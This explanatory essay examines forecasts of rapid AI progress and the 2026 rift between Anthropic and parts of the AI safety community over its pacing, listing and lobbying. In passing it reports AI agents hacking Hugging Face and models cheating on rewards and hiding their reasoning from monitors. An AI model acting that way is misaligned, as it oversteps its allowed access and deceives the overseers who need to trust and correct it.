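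The August 2026 decisions to raise the scenario's grade and to drop some old predictions from the calculation deserve more suspicion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the grade at between 70 and 90 percent of the predicted pace, but it left out the mid-2025 test scores, which the scenario had badly missed. It also left out predictions about computing power that had mostly come true, so it is unclear how much the omissions raised the grade. Still, a grade that leaves out old misses doesn't measure how accurate the whole forecast has been.

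The same update made all the team's forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. That condition is reasonable for people who want to know what the technology can do, but it also means that a missed date can't prove the team wrong if governments or companies slow AI down. The team itself is asking for a slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on the team's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Dorothy Martin also explained her failed prediction by saying that her group's efforts had averted the disaster. But a slowdown would leave public evidence, such as laws and idle data centres, so anyone could check whether it had happened.

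### What being wrong costs

When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, which put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he risked the money to be free to speak, and he would not have lost any more of it if his dates were wrong. His forecasts have also brought him rewards. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project blog.

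Bets penalize a wrong forecast more directly, because the forecaster loses money. The project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in its work, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind on an important forecast, and a bet to anyone who disagreed with one. These are small sums for an organization, but Jensen never paid his critics anything. In the EA Forum discussion of *AI 2027*, one commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

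In a bet on when AGI will arrive, the sceptic has to pay first, because a believer who expects the world to end or become unimaginably rich has little use for winnings afterwards. Suppose the sceptic pays $1,000 now, and the believer repays $2,500 in 2031 if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, the believer should accept if they put the chance of AGI by then above 60 percent. But the believer could also borrow from a bank, perhaps on better terms, so turning down the bet is weak evidence of doubt.

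Scoring many small forecasts is more informative than waiting for one large event. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and the result, so lower scores are better. If the predicted event doesn't happen within a year, a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09 and one of 3 percent scores 0.0009. A worse forecaster can get a better score on one question by luck, but luck matters much less over fifty questions.

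Forecasts of AI progress have so far missed in both directions. Forecasters in one survey expected AI to score 88 percent on a software engineering test by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that overshooting on benchmarks gave forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. The next year they undershot. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. He now rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, although he sympathizes with its outlook and chose which forecasts to compare.

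Two other forecasts of AGI by about 2027 are close to their deadlines. One is from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A 2026 EA Forum scorecard, also titled *Situational Awareness*, rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track in mid-2026 and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were open or too early to grade. The scorecard also lists what evidence would reverse each verdict, which few people who grade forecasts do.

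The other forecast came from Anthropic, which told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, predicted that this would be clearly false by the middle of 2027 and criticized Anthropic for leaving its probability unclear. "We expect" suggests a probability above half, but other remarks sounded less confident, and without a number the forecast can't be scored. Redwood has also had to correct itself. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher reports that two recent models did significantly better than expected.

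The end of 2027 will be a good test of Kokotajlo's views, but perhaps less decisive than people expect. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between him and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50 percent chance to AI overtaking every human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20 percent. If you trusted them equally and it didn't happen, your trust in Kokotajlo's view should fall only from 50 to about 38 percent. Erdil also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed. Smaller predictions like these can help show sooner which view is more accurate.

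### Living by a short timeline

People who believe a forecast also have to decide what to do with their money and careers. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he put the chance of AGI by then at about 50 percent. Soares, who helps run Yudkowsky's institute, told The Atlantic in the summer of 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. That same summer, Forbes interviewed Alice Blair, who had left MIT to work on AI safety and had worried that AGI might kill her before she could graduate.

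These are individual cases, and journalists look for striking ones. Research on the fear of nuclear war suggests that the effect on savings can be more widespread. The political scientist Bruce Russett and the economist Joel Slemrod reported in 1993, from surveys of Americans, that people who had come to think such a war less likely were saving more.

Even a very short AI timeline is a weaker reason to stop saving than it seems. At 5 percent a year after inflation, $10,000 grows to about $43,000 in 30 years. If there is a 50 percent chance that the money will be useless by then, its expected value is about $21,600, which is equivalent to a poor but still positive return of 2.6 percent a year. Someone who has saved nothing will need the money most if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

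Some career changes are easier to reverse than others. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, announced that they were leaving to join METR. Joe Carlsmith had joined Anthropic a year earlier, after nearly seven years at a grantmaker, where he worked partly on how soon advanced AI would come (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Experienced researchers like these can usually change jobs again. A student who leaves university without a degree may find it harder to change course, though many universities let people return.

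Revisions to a forecast can themselves tire people out. For most of 2023 and 2024, someone who followed Kokotajlo's median forecasts would have expected AGI in 2027. By the end of 2025 they would have expected it in about 2030, and by November 2026 quite possibly in 2027 again. Many people can work as hard as they can for two years, but activists burn out when they have to do it again each time the date moves.

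Urgency can also make forecasts worse. The November update opens by saying that its authors wanted to publish quickly and that it may contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They invited corrections, but readers who changed jobs that week would have acted before anyone had time to find any mistakes.

Mowshowitz gives useful advice for people in this position. He says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year. Someone following this advice might take the urgent job while still paying into a pension.

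## The 2026 break between Anthropic and its allies in AI safety

People who fear advanced AI and expect it within a few years have to decide whether to work for the companies building it. Many in the AI safety community who distrusted the other companies made an exception for Anthropic. In the autumn of 2026, some prominent members of the community publicly broke with Anthropic, just as it was first selling shares on the stock market.

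### From OpenAI to the stock market

Seven OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan that the group worried about safety and did not trust OpenAI's leaders with such a powerful technology. Some said Dario Amodei had also clashed personally with Sam Altman.

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and so did some of its money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety research, led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million. People also moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Carlsmith followed that November to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

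On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure it was under, but Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

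A headline in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) credited Coxon with three years at Anthropic, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, cites a report that Coxon joined Anthropic only in July, though other accounts put his time there at anywhere from six weeks to four months. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala) reports that he left two months before he would have received his first shares. So he gave up money to leave, but he had little time to see how Anthropic worked.

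The replies from Coxon's colleagues are therefore better evidence than his own posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His estimate is a personal guess, but his remark about the plan describes work he helps run. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

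Coxon's first post drew 169 million views in five days by X's count, 28 times as many as a similar resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024. paddo attributes the difference to the replies. They probably helped, but so did the timing, because people were already alarmed after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

Dario Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was starting to speed up its own development, including at Anthropic, and that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could have caused a catastrophe. The two men agreed about the danger, but Amodei wanted companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training, while Coxon had said that the situation might require a temporary ban on making models more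 capable.

The next quarrel was over a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden many state rules on AI. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, explained that the draft put Anthropic's older proposals into legal language, and that ideas such as pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so leaving out pacing suggested that Anthropic would settle for much less than Amodei had called for a month earlier.

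Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, as protesters stood outside its headquarters. By the end of the day investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

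The most careful company could still fit Adler's description if it were also the most likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose Anthropic has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of then losing control of it. Anthropic would add 6 percentage points to the total risk. A less careful rival with a 40 percent chance of being first and a 14 percent chance of then losing control would add 5.6. Adler was also describing the views of people he knows, and nobody seems to have polled the field.

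Five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that many employees of the two companies doubted that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Training by reward teaches a model to cheat whenever cheating scores better, and sources said the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

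Mills's report can't show how common these doubts are. It draws on more than two dozen sources, some of whom may work outside Anthropic, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. One proposal was for the companies to use their strongest models only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is hard to dispute, because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack.

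### The case for a careful company at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks one company can make a whole industry safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic invents a safety technique and publishes it, so rivals can copy it. Its responsible practices also attract researchers whom the rivals want to hire. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

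The effect is strongest when the careful company is in the lead, because few people copy a firm that is falling behind. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because sick people need the cures it could bring. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

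The evidence for the race to the top comes largely from Amodei's account of his recruiting, but at least one critic accepts part of the claim. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success helps a company influence policy. Anthropic has also made sacrifices for some of its caution. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's list of examples, which includes the company's support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, very strict filters against biological weapons, a delayed model, and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

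A safety researcher can join Anthropic for a narrower reason, without believing that the company does more good than harm. Carlsmith had spent years studying how AI systems might seek power, and by 2022 he put the chance of a resulting catastrophe by 2070 above 10 percent. Someone will decide how Claude should behave, whether or not Anthropic ought to exist, and a worried philosopher improves the outcome by taking that job if he would do it better than whoever else might take it. This argument works best for jobs like Carlsmith's and is much weaker for Coxon's old job, whose main product is a more capable model.

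### The case that it makes the race worse

Critics reply that each careful company is one more competitor. Suppose that any company reaching superintelligence first would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Anthropic then enters the race with a one-in-three chance of finishing first, cuts its own risk to 10 percent, and by its example leads the others to cut theirs to 18 percent. The overall risk falls from 20 percent to about 15. But if the extra competition adds five points to each company's risk by leaving less time for safety work, the overall risk rises to slightly more than 20 percent. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who share all of Amodei's fears can still disagree about whether he should have founded the company.

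Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed nine reasons to doubt that Anthropic means to slow down. They include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's own figure that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. He also pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy no longer includes the company's promise to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control.

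In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei called the chips, computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the leaked bill and two other matters better, and defended the new safety policy as necessary flexibility. The policy is the most serious item on Calvin's list. Flexibility is useful to a company that intends to be careful, but outsiders can't see its intentions and had relied on the promise.

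On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of 14 days nearly left him speechless.

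Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes for the sake of argument that Claude is six generations away from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days under the voluntary version add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days under the legal version would add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own standard the legal version might be long enough and the voluntary one is far too short. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model could keep doing research during each wait.

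Amodei can reply that a company that waits alone only lets its rivals catch up, but this also weakens the case for leading the race. CA23 thinks Anthropic's real plan is to get ahead and then spend its lead on safety research, and expects the lead to be less than a month. If so, a rival would overtake Anthropic before it completed two of its own waiting periods.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) judges the company by its leaders' stated beliefs. He isn't sure whether it is wrong to build something that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it more dangerously, but he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complains that when CNN asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei said that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon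 rejected this description of his views almost immediately.

A separate objection is that Anthropic captures the people who ought to be criticizing it. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), published on the day of the listing, argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that others should take the lead. This kind of capture can happen without anyone giving orders. An employee with $2 million in Anthropic shares would lose $200,000 if a slowdown cut the price by a tenth. A researcher at a nonprofit may hope to work at Anthropic one day, or may depend on a donor who works there. Sincere belief can have a similar effect. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argued that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business aggressively.

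The replies to Coxon show that this capture is incomplete. Anthropic's own researchers said publicly that the company had no adequate plan, two months before it sold shares. But Hubinger and the others also kept their jobs, and paddo thinks Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was too harsh even then, because Amodei had just committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators". These are outside experts who have the same kind of access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. They can report what they find, but Anthropic is not obliged to stop in response.

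How you judge all this depends largely on how hard you think alignment is. Mowshowitz finds Anthropic impressive if alignment mainly requires competent people who care about it, but thinks the outlook is grim for everyone if it is much harder. People who think it is the easier problem want the best company to win, while those who think it is the harder one believe it matters much less who wins.

### The other factions

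NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) warns against picturing two opposing sides. Even among people who take catastrophic risk seriously, there were at least four positions by late 2026, and some people held more than one.

| Position | Examples | What they want | View of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work from inside | Hubinger, Carlsmith | Better safety research and a slower pace | Flawed, but worth working for |
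| Oversee from outside | Calvin, Adler, METR | Binding rules, standards and independent checks | A company to watch, whatever its intentions |
| Stop | Soares, PauseAI, Stop AI | A halt or a ban | Part of the race |
| Keep humans in charge | Williams | Leaders without ties to the industry | Too close to the movement that should restrain it |

Members of the second group disagree with each other. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report and questioned its methods, but agreed that the current risk was low. The fourth group worries about motives as well as accidents. On the website that published Williams, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks warned that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful machines.

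Some outsiders see these as disputes within one group. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) treats effective altruism, the rationalists, AI safety and parts of the AI industry as a single "formation". Rao thinks its members are good at putting numbers on their uncertainty but bad at questioning the framework behind those numbers, including who is entitled to set priorities for everyone else. That criticism fits an argument over whether the risk is 10 or 20 percent, but it fits Coxon poorly because one of his main complaints was that private companies had no right to decide.

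### What research on schism predicts

In 1988 the sociologists Robert Liebman, John Sutton and Robert Wuthnow published a study of splits in American Protestant denominations between 1890 and 1980. They examined the organizations themselves, whereas scholars had usually explained such splits by doctrine or social class. Larger denominations split more often, and denominations that belonged to a federation of churches split less often.

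On that finding, Anthropic's growth to more than 5,000 employees should have made a split more likely. But so far people have left one at a time, and no group has reportedly left to found a rival, as the Amodeis did. This may be because of the cost. A congregation that leaves its denomination needs a minister and a hall, but researchers who leave Anthropic can't take the models or the computers with them. In 2021 a new company could start with $124 million, about a four-thousandth of the value of the computing deals on Calvin's list.

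AI safety has no federation like those the churches joined, but METR does some of the same work. It deals with several companies and has hired people who resigned from them. Someone who can no longer bear to work at Anthropic can move to METR without joining Anthropic's opponents.

The psychologists Fabio Sani and Stephen Reicher studied the end of the Italian Communist Party and the Church of England's 1992 decision to ordain women. The party renamed itself in 1991, and a minority left to found a new communist party. In both cases, many people on the losing side thought the change had betrayed the group's identity and that staying would mean belonging to a different group, while the other side thought it fulfilled that identity. Sani later found that people who felt able to voice their dissent were less inclined to leave.

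Their work fits the public argument of 2026 very well. Soares accuses Anthropic of failing its own ideals, and some people familiar with the company asked Nolan whether it had already betrayed its founding principles. Amodei answers that the company's theory of change "remains the same". Coxon's account fits less well. He described an organization that still believed, as it always had, that nobody else would act responsibly, and he left because he thought this belief was no excuse.

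The finding about dissent may also help explain why Hubinger stayed, since he could say in public that the company had no plan. The employees who spoke to Axios anonymously seem to have felt less free to speak openly, and several said executives were out of touch with the danger. If Sani is right, these employees are more likely to leave than Hubinger is.

In a 1966 paper, Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued that social movement organizations often change as they gain money and a secure place in society. They soften their goals, concentrate on keeping themselves going, and fall under the control of a few leaders. An older theory held that these changes were inevitable, but Zald and Ash thought they depended on such things as where the money comes from and how much the organization demands of its members.

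Anthropic has weakened its promises, as the older theory predicts. It dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own, and it now answers to shareholders. But Amodei now says publicly that slowing AI is essential. He writes that it made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Eleven days after the listing, he announced the waiting period and the delay to pretraining.

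The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, which suggests investors did not expect the delays to cost much. A better test of whether money has changed Anthropic's goals will come when caution would cost the company a lot, for instance if a finished model fails a safety check while a rival is about to release its own. Even then, if Anthropic released the model, outsiders might not be able to tell whether it did so out of greed or because of competition.

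### What the field lives on

Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety by 2023, including about $46 million that year, far more than any other donor. Most of the money came from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These figures predate the boom in Anthropic's value.

McAleese estimated that AI safety had roughly 600 technical and 500 other full-time workers in 2025. Anthropic could dominate a field that small with a small share of its staff. If 5 percent of its 5,000 employees work on safety, that is 250 people, equal to about two fifths of McAleese's technical total.

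Anthropic shares could soon matter more than either. The company has given 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to Mowshowitz, and its co-founders have promised to give away most of their equity. The fund's 5 percent was worth $88 billion at the first day's close and about $50 billion nine days later, when the company's value had fallen to nearer $1 trillion. The fund may have other priorities, but if it spent 1 percent of the lower value on AI safety, that $500 million would exceed everything McAleese counted from Open Philanthropy up to 2023.

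The AI safety field lost a big donor when FTX collapsed. If its main philanthropic funder also cut its grants, independent groups would suffer first. Safety teams inside AI companies would carry on, because the companies' revenue and investment fund them. The field would then depend even more on the companies it is supposed to watch.

Job cuts at the companies would do different damage. If they dismissed 100 safety researchers and nonprofits hired them all at a total cost of $300,000 each per year, the nonprofits would need $30 million a year, about two thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. The researchers would also lose daily access to unreleased models, which grants could not restore unless a company agreed to let outsiders in.

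A fall in Anthropic's share price would shrink future donations, perhaps by tens of billions of dollars. It would also leave staff and donors less rich, giving them less reason to protect the company, which critics like Williams might welcome. But groups that had already hired people because they expected donations would struggle to pay them.

These three sources of support could easily fail together. A crash in AI stocks would cut the value of the shares, push companies to lay off staff, and hurt other donors whose fortunes are in technology. Donors could protect the groups they support by selling some shares early and setting the cash aside, though employees of a newly listed company usually must wait several months to sell.
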